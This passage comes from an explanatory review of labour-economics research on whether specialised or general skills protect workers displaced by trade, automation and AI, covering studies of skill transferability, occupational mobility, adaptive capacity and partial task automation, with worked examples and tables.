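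Time out of work accounted for only about a quarter of the average loss. The rest came from lower earnings in the months when people had a job. Eggenberger and Backes-Gellner think lower hourly pay was the main reason, but their records do not include hours worked, so a specialist who took a part-time job would look much like one who took a pay cut.

The researchers also examined whether particular computer skills made specialists more adaptable. They classed office software, other standard software, data management and online research as generic IT skills, because these are useful alongside many other skills. Expert IT skills included programming, network configuration and computer-aided design. They then calculated how much of each apprenticeship curriculum covered each type.

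Among workers in highly specific occupations (1.5 standard deviations above average specificity), an extra percentage point of generic IT skills in the curriculum went with earnings about 8 per cent higher after job loss, while an extra percentage point of expert IT skills went with earnings about 9 per cent lower. One percentage point is a large change, since the average worker's curriculum had 1.7 per cent generic and 1.0 per cent expert IT skills. Neither type made a clear difference for workers in occupations with average or below-average specificity.

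Generic IT skills probably help specialists by raising the productivity of the few skills they can carry over to a new job. Workers with general skills need this help less because most of their skills carry over. But expert IT skills can narrow a specialist's options further. A technician who knows both an unusual trade and the design software for it may have to give up one or the other to find work.

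Outdated skills could explain some of the harm from expert IT skills. The negative effect appeared among specialists aged 35 and over but not clearly among younger ones. Among workers under 25 with average skill specificity, an extra percentage point of expert IT skills was associated with about 3 per cent higher earnings after job loss. These estimates are imprecise because they divide a small number of job losses among four age groups. The curricula also don't show whether an older worker had kept up with new software.

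### Longer searches and higher wages

Workers with specific skills may take longer to find a job but earn more when they find one that suits them. In *Labour market transitions after layoffs*, Rinawi and Backes-Gellner (2021) found that workers from more specific occupations changed jobs less often and were unemployed for longer, but had higher wages. They also found that people who found work in an occupation one standard deviation more specific earned about 9 per cent more.

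Laid-off specialists receive that premium only if they find work in an occupation that requires specific skills, so it is not the typical outcome for them. Some of the premium may also reflect ability, if employers choose the most capable applicants for specialised jobs.

*The two faces of worker specialization* (Barany and Holzheu, 2023) compares a specialist to a sprinter and a generalist to a decathlete. The sprinter is worse at most athletic events but has a better chance of winning a short race. Similarly, a specialist's advantage is worth little if there is no demand for the work they specialize in.

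In later work with French and American data, Barany and Holzheu (2025) measured specialisation by how far a worker's skills differ from those of other workers. Specialists tended to be very good at some things and poor at others, and fewer jobs were close to their skills. Displaced specialists took longer to find work but earned more once they did. Among workers with the same overall level of skill, specialisation tended to reduce the value of unemployment, meaning what a person without a job can expect from the future, so the slower search seems to have outweighed the higher wage.

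This need not contradict the German result that specialists gained overall from trade. Barany and Holzheu estimate the prospects of people who are already out of work, while the German figures also include specialists who kept their jobs and benefited from rising exports. Specialising can benefit workers on average and still leave those who lose their jobs worse off.

### How far displaced workers have to move

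A displaced worker's loss also depends on the next job. Nawakitphaitoon and Ormiston (2015) compared people's old and new occupations in four rounds of the US Displaced Worker Survey, from 2004 to 2010, and found that those who moved to similar work lost less. Each increase in similarity helped less than the one before, so avoiding a complete change of work seems to matter more than finding a perfect match.

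Manning and Aguirre report a later estimate by the same researchers, in which a 10 percentage point increase in the transferability of skills went with earnings losses 1 to 4 per cent smaller. The size of this effect depends on whether the percentages are shares of the loss or of earnings. For a worker who would otherwise lose 20 per cent of earnings, a 4 per cent reduction would bring the loss down to 19.2 per cent on the first reading and 16 per cent on the second. A 1 per cent reduction is small on either reading.

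Pay closely follows the mix of skills an occupation requires, so a worker can change occupation without a large loss if the new job needs much the same skills. Eggenberger and colleagues cite Gathmann and Schönberg as evidence for the link between pay and skills, along with Maxim Poletaev and Chris Robinson, who studied American workers displaced by plant closures.

The level at which a new job uses skills matters as well as its distance from the old one, because a promotion can also take a worker into a very different job. Voluntary and involuntary moves tend to change the skills people use by similar amounts. But voluntary moves often lead to jobs that use skills at a higher level, while involuntary ones tend to lead to jobs that use them at a lower level and pay less.

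Research by Neffke and co-authors, summarised by Manning and Aguirre, found that displaced German workers who moved to jobs demanding more skills took up to seven years to reach the earnings they would have had if they had not been displaced. Those who moved to less demanding jobs never caught up. The choice of job may not have caused this difference, since people with better prospects may have been more likely to get the demanding jobs.

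Lost skills are also only one reason displaced workers earn less. Neffke, Nedelkoska and Wiederhold (2023) list others that researchers have proposed, including losing a job at a firm that paid unusually well, the time and expense of searching for a new one, and employers' suspicion of people who have been unemployed. Someone with completely general skills could still lose a lot of income for these reasons, as Swiss office workers did.

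### How automation differs from trade and plant closures

Studies of plant closures include many people who find the same job elsewhere, so they probably understate what specialists would lose if the occupation itself declined.

Research on firm closures suggests that workers with more specific skills lose more when demand for their job falls. *Industry- and occupation-specific human capital* finds that wages fell more for workers who changed both industry and occupation than for those who changed only one. It also finds that skills are more specific to occupations than to industries. Import competition can force toolmakers out of one industry while other industries still need them. Automation may instead remove the occupation and leave the industry in place, so workers would lose the use of the skills that are harder to transfer.

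The German trade study compares regions with different exposure to trade, so it cannot measure a loss that affects the whole country equally. If a machine reduced toolmakers' earnings by 20 per cent in every region, comparing the regions would show no effect. Workers in the study could also move away from the regions with the most competition, but moving would not help if every region adopted the machine.

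Automation can also affect only particular skills, while an increase in imports reduces demand for many kinds of workers in a region at once. This difference could help some specialists. In the earlier example based on Lazear's model, a machine that took over the specialist's main skill reduced the expected output from the best of five job offers from 7 to 4.5. Suppose the machine instead took over all the work that relied mostly on the specialist's weaker skill. If the remaining jobs were spread evenly above a weight of 0.5 on the stronger skill, the specialist's expected output would rise to 7.5, because every offer would rely mostly on that skill. The example assumes that the specialist still gets five offers and that nobody else competes for them.

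The trade evidence therefore suggests that specialists lose more when their options shrink unexpectedly. It does not show that specialists are more vulnerable to automation in general, because a technology that mainly replaced general skills might reduce clerks' options more than those of dental technicians.

Automation could be more or less harmful than trade, depending on its timing. If a firm introduces machines slowly, it can stop hiring and wait for people to retire, so fewer workers are suddenly laid off. New workers can also avoid occupations that they expect to decline, as some Germans seem to have done after the 1990s. Workers in their fifties who have already spent decades in the occupation benefit less from advance warning.

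### Evidence from new technology

Studies of technological change avoid some of these problems because they do not need to use trade as a proxy. Kogan and co-authors used patents to trace new technologies and compared the patents' text with descriptions of each job's tasks. They distinguished technologies that replace labour from those that make workers more productive, and linked both to American workers' earnings. Technologies that replace labour reduced earnings and increased job loss among workers in general.

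According to Manning and Aguirre, Kogan and co-authors found that technologies that make workers more productive also reduced the earnings of older workers but had almost no effect on younger ones, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. This is probably because the new technology required different knowledge and made experience with the old one less valuable. An experienced machinist could therefore earn less even if a new machine increased the demand for machinists.

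In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (2023), Carter Braxton and Bledi Taska used online job adverts to identify occupations that had begun to require new skills. They estimated that technological change accounted for 45 per cent of the fall in earnings after job loss. Workers who lacked the new skills could not get the new jobs in their old occupation, so they moved to occupations where their existing skills were still useful but the pay was lower.

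This loss differs from the one in the German trade study, where imports reduced the demand for toolmakers without changing what a toolmaker needed to know. In Braxton and Taska's account, employers may still be hiring in the occupation, but a displaced worker no longer qualifies. A specificity score based on the old skills would not capture this loss, because the worker's own occupation would count as a perfect match.

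Retraining could reduce such losses, but it takes longer when the new skills are unfamiliar. Adão and co-authors found that economies adjust more slowly to a new technology when it requires skills very different from those most workers have. If so, how much a worker's old skills differ from the new ones matters more than how rare the old skills are. A specialist whose skills are close to those the technology requires could adapt faster than a generalist who has to learn them from the beginning.

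The studies by Kogan and co-authors and by Braxton and Taska show that technology can reduce the value of experience even where the occupation survives. They do not show directly that specialists lose more from automation, because neither mainly compares specific with general skill bundles. The German and Swiss studies do compare workers by specificity, but they measure losses from trade and job separations rather than automation. A direct test would take a single technology and follow workers after it arrived, comparing those whose jobs were equally exposed but whose skills differed in specificity.

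## Can workers in exposed jobs move to jobs that are less exposed?

Some can, but the jobs they can get most easily are often exposed to the same technology. New technologies tend to affect groups of occupations that need similar skills, and workers tend to move within those groups. A measure of how well workers' skills transfer to other jobs may therefore overstate how many safe options they have.

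### Similar jobs tend to be exposed together

Checking invoices and checking laboratory records are different tasks, but both require attention to detail. *Is Our Human Capital General Enough to Withstand the Current Wave* (Nedelkoska, Diodato and Neffke, 2018) found that knowledge, skills and abilities are general across jobs, while tasks are not. Comparing jobs only by their tasks would therefore make workers look less adaptable than they are.

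Nedelkoska and colleagues found that automation is concentrated among occupations that share the same knowledge, skills and abilities. For example, a machine that can check invoices may soon be able to check laboratory records too. Compared with other workers, those in the affected occupations were more likely to be unemployed, and when they changed occupation, the new job required skills less similar to those of the old one. Automation may not explain all of the unemployment, since these occupations probably also differ from others in pay and education.

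Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, found similar clustering for AI. Fan had ChatGPT judge whether robots, machinery and ordinary software, which Fan calls automation, could do each of 19,200 O*NET tasks without human intervention, and whether generative AI could. This test is stricter than Eloundou and colleagues' requirement that a language model halve the time a task takes, but ChatGPT still judged that AI could potentially do about a third of the tasks.

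Fan then used about 200 O*NET ratings to measure how heavily 306 occupations rely on cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills. Occupations that rely heavily on manual skills were the most exposed to automation, and those that rely heavily on cognitive skills were the most exposed to AI. The table shows the share of tasks exposed in five occupations.

| | Exposed to AI | Exposed to automation |
|---|---|---|
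| Economists | 86% | 31% |
| Electrical engineers | 71% | 19% |
| Chief executives | 28% | 3% |
| Licensed practical nurses | 8% | 47% |
| Textile machine operators | 2% | 51% |

A data analyst could fairly easily become a financial analyst or a market researcher, but Fan notes that both jobs are about as exposed to AI as data analysis. Some other jobs that rely on cognitive skills, such as management, are less exposed. Electrical engineers are two and a half times as exposed as chief executives, although both jobs rely on cognitive skills to almost the same degree. However, few engineers can expect to become chief executives.

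### How clustering affects wages

In Fan's model, people differ in how productive they would be in each occupation, and they choose the one that suits them best at current wages. Someone who is good at one cognitive job is likely to be good at others, so a person's productivity is correlated across jobs that use the same skill. Fan treats the strength of this correlation, ρ (rho), as the skill's transferability. ρ is 0 if how good someone is at one job is unrelated to how good they are at another, and it approaches 1 if the same people are good at both.

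When demand for an occupation falls, so does its wage, and some workers leave. Their departure limits the fall for those who stay. The part of the fall that remains is

pass-through = σ ÷ (σ + mobility)

Here σ (sigma) measures how readily employers can replace one occupation's work with another's. Mobility measures how strongly workers respond to wage differences between the affected jobs and others. A mobility of 2 means that a 1 per cent rise in an occupation's relative wage attracts about 2 per cent more workers.

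How easily workers can move depends on which types of skill the unaffected jobs use. Fan estimates mobility at 1.10 between jobs that use different types of skill and 4.8 between cognitive jobs. Standard models, which assume that all moves are equally easy, give a single figure of 3.12.

Suppose there are four occupations of equal size, two cognitive and two manual, and mobility within each pair is 4.8. A technology then reduces demand for two of them by enough to cut their wages by 20 per cent if nobody moved. The table uses Fan's formulas with σ = 1.34, which matches the 30 per cent pass-through Fan reports for standard models. It leaves out any gain in total output, which would raise all wages equally.

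| | Wages in affected jobs | Wages in other jobs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cognitive jobs affected | −15.5% | −4.5% | 11.0 points |
| One cognitive and one manual job affected | −12.2% | −7.8% | 4.4 points |
| Standard model, any two jobs affected | −13.0% | −7.0% | 6.0 points |

The average wage falls by 10 per cent in every row, but workers whose jobs the technology affects bear more of the loss when those jobs are clustered around the same skill. If the technology affects both cognitive jobs, their workers can escape only into manual work, and few do. If it affects one cognitive job and one manual job, workers can move to the other job that uses the same skill. More workers then compete for the unaffected jobs, so wages there fall further.

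Fan used the spread of automation since the 1980s to estimate mobility. Fan first compared the wages of the same people in the same occupation over time, using a long-running American household survey. By 2019, automation had reduced wages in the most exposed occupations by about 45 per cent relative to unexposed ones. The relative fall in these occupations' average wages was only about 26 per cent, because the less productive workers tended to leave. Fan then looked at how employment had shifted between occupations in response.

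Estimated transferability was 0.77 for cognitive skills, 0.75 for interpersonal skills and 0.48 for manual skills. Mobility between manual jobs was therefore only 2.1, less than half the figure for cognitive jobs. Automation mainly affected manual jobs, so it reduced wages where workers had the fewest alternatives. Among production workers, 40 to 45 per cent of the fall in demand passed through to wages, compared with 20 to 50 per cent across all occupations. Changing occupation recovered only about a fifth of the wages lost to automation. For example, if automation would have reduced a group's wages by 10 per cent, moves to other jobs would have cut the average loss to about 8 per cent.

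These results suggest that cognitive workers could adjust to AI more easily than production workers adjusted to automation, if both had the same amount of time. Employment shifts have absorbed about two-thirds of the changes in demand that automation has caused since 1985. In Fan's simulation of AI reaching the same scale by 2030, employment shifts would at first absorb less than a third.

The difference between the estimates for cognitive and manual skills, 0.77 and 0.48, could be due to chance, since their standard errors are 0.13 and 0.18. The three types of skill are also broad. A chemist and a lawyer both rely heavily on cognitive skills, but neither could do the other's job. Many specialists may therefore be unable to move easily to another cognitive job, even though the average for cognitive skills is high.

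### Competition for the remaining jobs

Fan's model has no unemployment, because wages adjust until everyone has a job. In *Automation and occupational mobility* (2019), del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues instead modelled how people look for work when some occupations shrink and others grow. They built a network of 464 occupations from American workers' moves between occupations from 2010 to 2017.

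In each round of the simulation, every unemployed person applies for one job. They are more likely to apply to an occupation if it has many vacancies and if workers from their old occupation often move there. Each employer with a vacancy then hires one of the applicants at random, and the rest try again in the next round.

Whether workers find new jobs depends on how many people apply in the same part of the network. If 40 people apply for 10 vacancies in one part and 10 people apply for 40 vacancies in another, and neither group can apply for the other's jobs, only about a quarter of the first group find work. About nine people in the second group do, and most of the vacancies there stay open. About 31 people remain unemployed, even though there are as many vacancies as people overall.

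del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used Frey and Osborne's scores to move demand from occupations at high risk of automation to those at low risk, while keeping the total number of jobs the same. Unemployment rose substantially for about a decade. It was roughly 25 per cent higher than it would have been if workers could have moved freely between all occupations.

Occupations with the same risk of automation could have very different outcomes. Dispatchers and pharmacy aides both had a 72 per cent probability of automation, but in the simulation, long-term unemployment rose by 19 per cent among dispatchers and fell by about the same amount among pharmacy aides. The difference must come largely from the jobs they could move to and the number of people competing for those jobs.

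Automation can also hurt workers in safe occupations. By Frey and Osborne's scores, statistical technicians are at more risk than childcare workers, but the technicians may have the skills for several growing occupations. Childcare workers could face competition from people who have lost other jobs. Manning and Aguirre similarly describe displaced clerical workers moving into child care and changing the prospects of existing childcare workers. In *AI Automation and Labor Market Outcomes*, Koca (2025) argues that exposed workers can limit their wage losses by switching to their next-best occupation, but that this creates competition for the people already working there.

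General skills make a job easier for newcomers to enter, which is a disadvantage for the workers already in it. Specific skills can protect workers in a stable occupation by keeping newcomers out, but they can also keep workers from leaving a shrinking occupation.

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues assume that wages do not change and that people can move anywhere in the country. They also keep the network fixed. In practice, workers whose usual alternatives disappeared might try jobs that few people from their occupation had ever taken, and employers who could not fill their vacancies might pay more or offer training. Frey and Osborne's scores are also too old to show which occupations AI will affect most, so the simulation is more useful for showing how competition spreads than for predicting what will happen to dispatchers.

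### Where workers in declining occupations go

Data on actual moves show that many workers who leave one declining occupation enter another. In *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, Song, Brand and colleagues studied Americans in occupations with high exposure to language models between 2018 and 2024. They classified occupations as growing, stable or declining based on the government's ten-year employment projections. The table converts the shares they report into percentages of the people who left each type of occupation.

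| Type of occupation they left | Moved to declining | Moved to stable | Moved to growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Stable | 23% | 47% | 29% |
| Growing | 18% | 33% | 50% |

In the study by Song and colleagues, 38 per cent of workers in declining occupations moved to another declining occupation and 28 per cent moved to a growing one. They describe the first move as 5.2 times more likely than the second, which overstates the imbalance. The figure of 5.2 comes from a statistical model that allows for the size of each destination, and it compares the odds for these workers with the odds for people leaving stable occupations.

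Workers leaving declining occupations were also more likely to move up if they went to a growing occupation. Song and colleagues counted a move as upward if typical earnings in the new occupation were at least 5 per cent higher. For a middle-aged worker with a high school education, the estimated chance of moving up was 30 per cent for a move to another declining occupation and 43 per cent for a move to a growing one, so most such workers who moved to a growing occupation would not move up.

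Song and colleagues found no simple relationship between an occupation's exposure to AI and its projected growth. Information security analysts and typists are both highly exposed, but employment is expected to grow for analysts and shrink for typists. A typist might do better to move to a growing occupation with high exposure than to a shrinking one with none. Most of the moves in the study happened before language models were in wide use, so AI probably caused few of them.

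### Savings, location and transferable skills

Manning and Aguirre's index of adaptive capacity gives a more optimistic picture. The index has a correlation of 0.50 with exposure to language models, measured by the β score, so workers in more exposed occupations tend to be better placed to cope with losing a job. This is mostly because they tend to have more savings.

The index has four parts:

- Savings: the typical worker's wealth, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles and subtracting unsecured debt.
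- Transferability: how closely the occupation's skills and activities match those of other jobs.
- Local density: how many workers there are per square mile in the areas where people in the occupation live.
- Age: the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

Manning and Aguirre put the four parts on a common scale, averaged them with equal weight and ranked the occupations by the result. Suppose an occupation is 1 standard deviation above average for savings, 0.6 above for density, 0.5 below for transferability and 0.3 above for its share of older workers, which counts against it. Its score is (1 + 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.3) ÷ 4 = 0.2, so the occupation counts as better than average even though its skills transfer poorly.

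The table shows six occupations from the most exposed quarter. A capacity of 14 means the average worker in the occupation is better placed than 14 per cent of American workers.

| Occupation | Exposure (β) | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (excluding legal, medical and executive) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
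| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |
| Web and digital interface designers | 68% | 100 | 111,000 |

The first three occupations account for about 5 million of the 6.1 million workers who have high exposure and low adaptive capacity. The 6.1 million are 4.2 per cent of the workforce in the study. They make up a larger share of workers in college towns and state capitals, where universities and government offices employ many clerical staff, than in technology centres such as San Jose and Seattle.

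Of the index's four parts, savings correlate most strongly with exposure, at 0.59, followed by local density at 0.43. Transferability correlates at only 0.23, so exposure accounts for about 5 per cent of the differences in transferability between occupations. Exposed workers seem to have slightly more transferable skills than others, but their high scores on the index come much more from their savings and where they live. Accountants and computer programmers have only moderate scores among exposed occupations, despite their savings, because they have relatively specialised skills or are older.

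Savings help people get through unemployment, but they do not create other jobs. Manning and Aguirre cite research by Card and co-authors in which severance pay worth two months' earnings let people search longer but did not noticeably raise their wages in the next job. Dense labour markets are more likely to help people find work, but they will help less if AI reduces demand for the same occupations across a city.

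The index also takes little account of whether the jobs a worker could move to are exposed. Manning and Aguirre calculate transferability as an average of an occupation's similarity to every other occupation, weighted by

employment × (1 + projected growth over ten years)

An occupation that the government expects to shrink by a tenth therefore still counts for 90 per cent of its current size. Suppose a clerk's skills have a similarity of 0.9 to half of all jobs and 0.3 to the other half. The clerk's transferability is 0.60 if neither half is expected to grow or shrink. If the similar jobs are expected to shrink by a tenth and the others to grow by a tenth, transferability falls only to 0.57. If AI eliminated all the similar jobs, it would fall to 0.30. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that if AI made whole skills redundant across many occupations, workers whose skills transfer well today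 could face very different options.

Dimitris Papanikolaou, an economist at Northwestern University, commented on an earlier draft in *Discussion of "AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers"* (2025). Papanikolaou argued that the weights should not be equal but should reflect evidence on how much each characteristic helps people withstand displacement. With equal weights, savings one standard deviation above average cancel out transferability one standard deviation below average, although the two may not be worth the same to someone who has lost a job. Papanikolaou also suggested a version of the index that includes housing, since many households keep most of their savings in their homes.

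Papanikolaou's main objection is that exposure is not the same as displacement, partly because even rising demand for a job may not help the people already in it. In patent research he did with Kogan and others, the technologies that made workers more productive raised the earnings of new entrants but reduced those of older workers. Losses were also especially large for people who earned more than their peers in the same occupation and industry. Papanikolaou thinks these higher earners had valuable skills that were specific to the occupation and did not transfer easily. An experienced specialist may therefore find it harder to stay in a changing occupation than an outsider would find it to enter.

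### Do diverse skills make it easier to move?

Specialists seem more likely to move to less exposed jobs if they also have skills in other fields. In *Navigating the skill diversity frontier*, Carpanelli, Duszynski and Stephany (2026) measured the skills of about 2.4 million American workers on LinkedIn between 2020 and 2022, then followed their careers from 2023 to 2025. The workers listed 16,753 different skills in total.

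Carpanelli and colleagues measured specialisation with local reaching centrality, the network measure that Hosseinioun and colleagues used to rank skills. Workers count as more specialised if more of their skills lie near the ends of the network's paths. For example, generative AI is near the end of a path that starts with statistics and passes through machine learning.

They measured diversity separately, by sorting skills into domains and calculating how evenly each worker's skills were spread across them:

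diversity = e^(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is the share of the worker's skills in each domain. Someone with four skills in one domain and four in another has a diversity of 2. Someone with seven skills in one domain and one in the other has a diversity of about 1.5, because the second domain has only a small share of their skills.

Carpanelli and colleagues then divided the workers into 100 groups by specialisation and compared each person's diversity with the highest in the same group, which they call the diversity frontier. If the frontier is 4, a worker with a diversity of 2 scores 0.5. They expected the frontier to be highest at intermediate levels of specialisation, because specialists such as radiologists have little time to learn other fields, and the skills that generalists such as general managers add tend to overlap with the broad ones they already have.

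In this study, specialised workers who also had skills outside their speciality were more likely to learn new skills, gain a promotion and move to an occupation less exposed to AI than equally specialised workers with narrower skills. Specialisation itself was most strongly associated with working in a better-paid occupation.

A diverse set of skills can still be a specific bundle. Lazear's software managers, for example, combine skills from three fields and would count as diverse on LinkedIn. If automation ended their current jobs, they could look for work in any of those fields but would probably earn less. Diverse skills may therefore help people avoid exposed jobs without protecting their pay.

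The LinkedIn results do not show that learning unrelated skills causes people to move to safer jobs, because ambitious workers may both learn more and change jobs more often. Carpanelli and colleagues controlled for how many skills people listed and how often they updated their profiles, but could not observe ambition directly. The frontier also depends on the person with the most diverse listed skills in each group of about 24,000, and that person may have exaggerated them. The study covers career moves in general, many of them presumably voluntary, so it is weaker evidence about people who have just lost a job.

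### When safer jobs require experience in exposed ones

Some less exposed jobs are hard to reach without first working in a more exposed one. A junior analyst may learn enough from preparing data and drafting reports to manage other analysts later. If AI takes over the junior work, beginners may lose the usual way to qualify for the senior job, even if that job survives. Transferable skills would be of little help to them because they have not yet had the chance to acquire those skills.

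Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, model an economy in which people begin in junior jobs and use the experience to move into more productive ones. Automating the junior tasks shifts earnings to later in life. This makes careers that require experience less attractive to young people, because they value money earned later less than money earned now.

Suppose a career pays 30 in its junior stage and 80 in its senior stage, and young people count senior pay at half its amount. The career is worth 30 + 40 = 70 to them. If automation reduces junior pay to 20 and raises senior pay to 90, total pay is still 110, but the career is now worth 20 + 45 = 65 to them. A young person for whom another career is worth 68 would have chosen this one before the change but not after.

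As fewer people choose such careers, the number of experienced workers falls. Asriyan and colleagues found that automation can then reduce the economy's long-run output if the machines save little money. A machine that costs almost as much as the junior workers it replaces brings little benefit, while the economy keeps losing experienced workers for as long as young people avoid the career.

The transition in the model is Pareto efficient, which means that no policy could make some people better off without making others worse off. The model therefore does not imply that governments should stop this kind of automation. Protecting junior jobs could raise output in the long run, but it would leave some people worse off.

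Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, study a similar problem with a model in which workers learn from the tasks they perform and can later become managers. In this model, automating a task removes both work and a chance to learn. How much this matters in practice depends on whether beginners can learn the same things in other ways, such as by checking a machine's work or through longer formal training.

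Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *Career Values for Labor Markets*, measured the "career value" of occupations, the long-run value of what people earn in a job and in the jobs it leads to. They found that career values stagnated between 2000 and 2016 even though wages rose, because workers' chances of moving up got worse. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Automation Doesn't Just Cut Jobs, It Slows Career Progression*, the researchers also linked better opportunities to move up with a 1.1 percentage point increase in college education. This fits the assumption that people invest less in skills when they expect less from their later careers.

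## Who gains and who loses when only part of a job is automated?

When a machine takes over one task in a job, workers who are good at the remaining tasks tend to gain, and workers who were best at the automated task tend to lose. Two people with the same job and the same pay can therefore end up earning very different amounts, even if both stay in work. The effect on the occupation's overall pay depends on which tasks are automated. Automating the easier tasks can leave fewer people qualified for the job and raise its pay, while automating the hardest ones lets more people in and lowers pay.

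In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2026) give the example of nineteenth-century weavers, based on the economist James Bessen's study of a Massachusetts textile company. Handloom weavers performed 14 of 17 weaving tasks. By 1883, weavers performed only nine, two of them less often than before. Mills still employed many weavers, who now spent more of their time fixing faults and looking after several looms at once. Freund and Mann call this kind of change "job transformation".

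### How automating one task changes a worker's pay

In Freund and Mann's model, an occupation is a weighted bundle of tasks, and each worker has a separate skill level for each task. A task's weight is the share of working time it takes up. Apart from random variation, a worker's pay is

log wage = occupation-wide part + Σ (weight of task × log of skill at task)

The sum covers all the tasks that people still do. This is close to Lazear's formula, except that the weights apply to tasks and the logarithms make skills multiply rather than add.

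When a machine takes over a task, the task's weight falls to zero and the other weights rise in proportion. In one of Freund and Mann's examples, an occupation has four tasks with weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. Automating the first leaves the others with weights of 0.5, 0.125 and 0.375. The change in a worker's pay is then

change in log wage = change in occupation-wide part + old weight of automated task × (average log skill at remaining tasks − log skill at automated task)

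The average uses the new weights. The occupation-wide part of the formula is the same for everyone in the job and combines the share of output that now pays for machines, the extra output the machines make possible, and any change in the price of what the occupation produces. The rest of the formula differs from person to person and is negative for anyone who is better at the automated task than at the others.

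Suppose three lawyers each spend half their time on documents and half with clients. The two tasks have equal weight, so each lawyer's wage is the square root of the product of their skill levels in the two tasks, and all three earn 100. A machine then takes over the documents.

| | Skill with documents | Skill with clients | Wage before | Wage after | Wage after, if the occupation-wide part also falls by 10% |
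|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document specialist | 125 | 80 | 100 | 80 | 72 |
| Client specialist | 80 | 125 | 100 | 125 | 112.5 |
| Balanced lawyer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

The three lawyers have the same exposure to the technology, and their occupation's skill bundle is equally specific for all of them, so neither measure would predict who gains. Automation affects a lawyer's pay more if the lawyer is better at one task than the other, but whether pay rises or falls depends on which task that is.

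Partial automation has smaller effects. If the machine could do only 40 per cent of the document work, documents would still take up 37.5 per cent of a lawyer's time. Excluding any occupation-wide change, the document specialist would earn about 95 and the client specialist about 106.

The occupation's average wage can also rise while its original workers lose. Suppose the occupation-wide part falls by 10 per cent and the document specialist leaves for another job that pays 85. The three original lawyers, including the one who left, now earn 95.8 on average, about 4 per cent less than before. The replacement has a skill of 120 with clients but only 40 with documents, and would have earned 69 as a lawyer before the change but now earns 108. The three people now working as lawyers therefore earn 103.5 on average. Comparing only the occupation's average pay before and after would show a gain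 of 3.5 per cent.

### Why a little exposure can help and a lot can hurt

People tend to choose jobs that reward what they are good at. If handling documents is only a small part of a job, most people in it chose it for something else, and automating that work gives them more time for their strengths. If handling documents is most of the job, many people in it chose it because they were good at that work.

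Suppose the same two specialists work in jobs that suit them better. The client specialist's job is 80 per cent clients and 20 per cent documents, and the document specialist's is 20 per cent clients and 80 per cent documents. Both earn about 114. If a machine takes over all the documents, the client specialist's wage rises to 125, a gain of 9 per cent, and the document specialist's falls to 80, a loss of 30 per cent. Although their skills are symmetric, the worker in the more exposed job loses much more than the other gains.

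### Estimating skills from careers

Nobody has measured how good workers are at every task, so Freund and Mann inferred these skills from people's pay and choice of job. Suppose software engineers only write code, while economists write both code and reports. If someone has worked in both jobs, Freund and Mann can estimate their coding skill from their pay as an engineer, then use that estimate and their pay as an economist to work out their writing skill. If someone has only been an economist, that choice suggests that their coding was not good enough to make engineering more attractive.

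The data come from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which has followed a group of Americans since 1979. In the 2025 version of their study, Freund and Mann used 110,618 observations of 6,033 workers up to 2018. They sorted about 19,000 O*NET tasks into 38 groups by the skills they require, such as "Processing and Analyzing Records", and the workers' jobs into 93 occupational groups. They then estimated the averages, spreads and correlations of the 38 skills by finding the values that best accounted for the careers and wages in the survey.

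The weights came from a language model, which estimated how people in each occupation divide their time. These estimates agreed closely with O*NET's importance ratings and with a German survey in which workers reported how they spent their time. They also suggest that most jobs are bundles of tasks, since a single task took up more than half of working time in only two of the 93 groups of occupations.

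Simulated workers, like real ones, tend to move to occupations with similar tasks, which suggests that the method picks up real skills. But they move too often. In the 2025 version, only 18 per cent stayed in the same occupation from one year to the next, compared with 63 per cent in the survey, because the model leaves out the expense and difficulty of changing occupation. The model therefore probably exaggerates how much people gain by moving into transformed jobs. It also assumes that skills never change, so Freund and Mann suggest reading the results as effects over three to five years.

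### What the model projects for language models

In 2025, Freund and Mann simulated a machine that took over all of "Processing and Analyzing Records", the task group most exposed to language models. Average pay rose most in the most exposed occupations, such as financial clerks, but the people already working in them lost on average. Those who left tended to be much better at records work than at other tasks, and they took large pay cuts. Those who stayed were no more specialised in records than the general population, and many gained because they could spend more time on customers and coordination.

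People who moved into the exposed occupations gained the most. Their weak record-keeping had shut them out, and the machine removed that obstacle. A technology can therefore make an occupation's skills more transferable for outsiders while reducing the value of some insiders' skills.

Occupational averages are likely to be a worse guide to what happens to individual workers with language models than they were with industrial robots. Freund and Mann estimate that people differ much more in how well they process records or edit text than in how well they do physical labour or detailed manual tasks. Workers' pay changes by similar amounts when a robot takes over a task that most of them do about equally well, but the changes differ more from person to person when a language model takes over a task that some do far better than others.

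The 2026 version is more realistic because it lets the prices of different occupations' output adjust and automates part of every task instead of the whole of one. The automated part is the share of O*NET tasks in each group that Eloundou and colleagues rate as fully automatable. In this scenario, machines are only just good enough to be worth using, so it leaves out the larger productivity gains that better machines might bring.

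In this version, Freund and Mann found that workers in moderately exposed occupations gained on average, while those in highly exposed ones lost. This pattern disappeared when they held the task weights fixed, so the gains at moderate exposure come from people spending more time on what they do best, not simply from cheaper machines.

People who stayed in highly exposed occupations had both the biggest gains and the biggest losses. Those who gained had usually chosen the job for skills that the machine did not replace. Freund and Mann describe those who lost as "trapped", because the wages they could have earned in their most likely alternative occupations also fell, since those jobs relied on the same automated tasks. Fan found the same clustering problem in cognitive work.

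In the projections, social skills and skilled manual work gained value, while analytical skills lost value. The division between general and specific skills does not explain this. Social skills are general and most skilled trades rely on specific skills, yet both gained. Analytical skills include some that are widely used and others that only a few professions use. Low earners gained slightly more overall because high earners tend to have more analytical skill, but average effects differed by no more than a few per cent across the pay scale.

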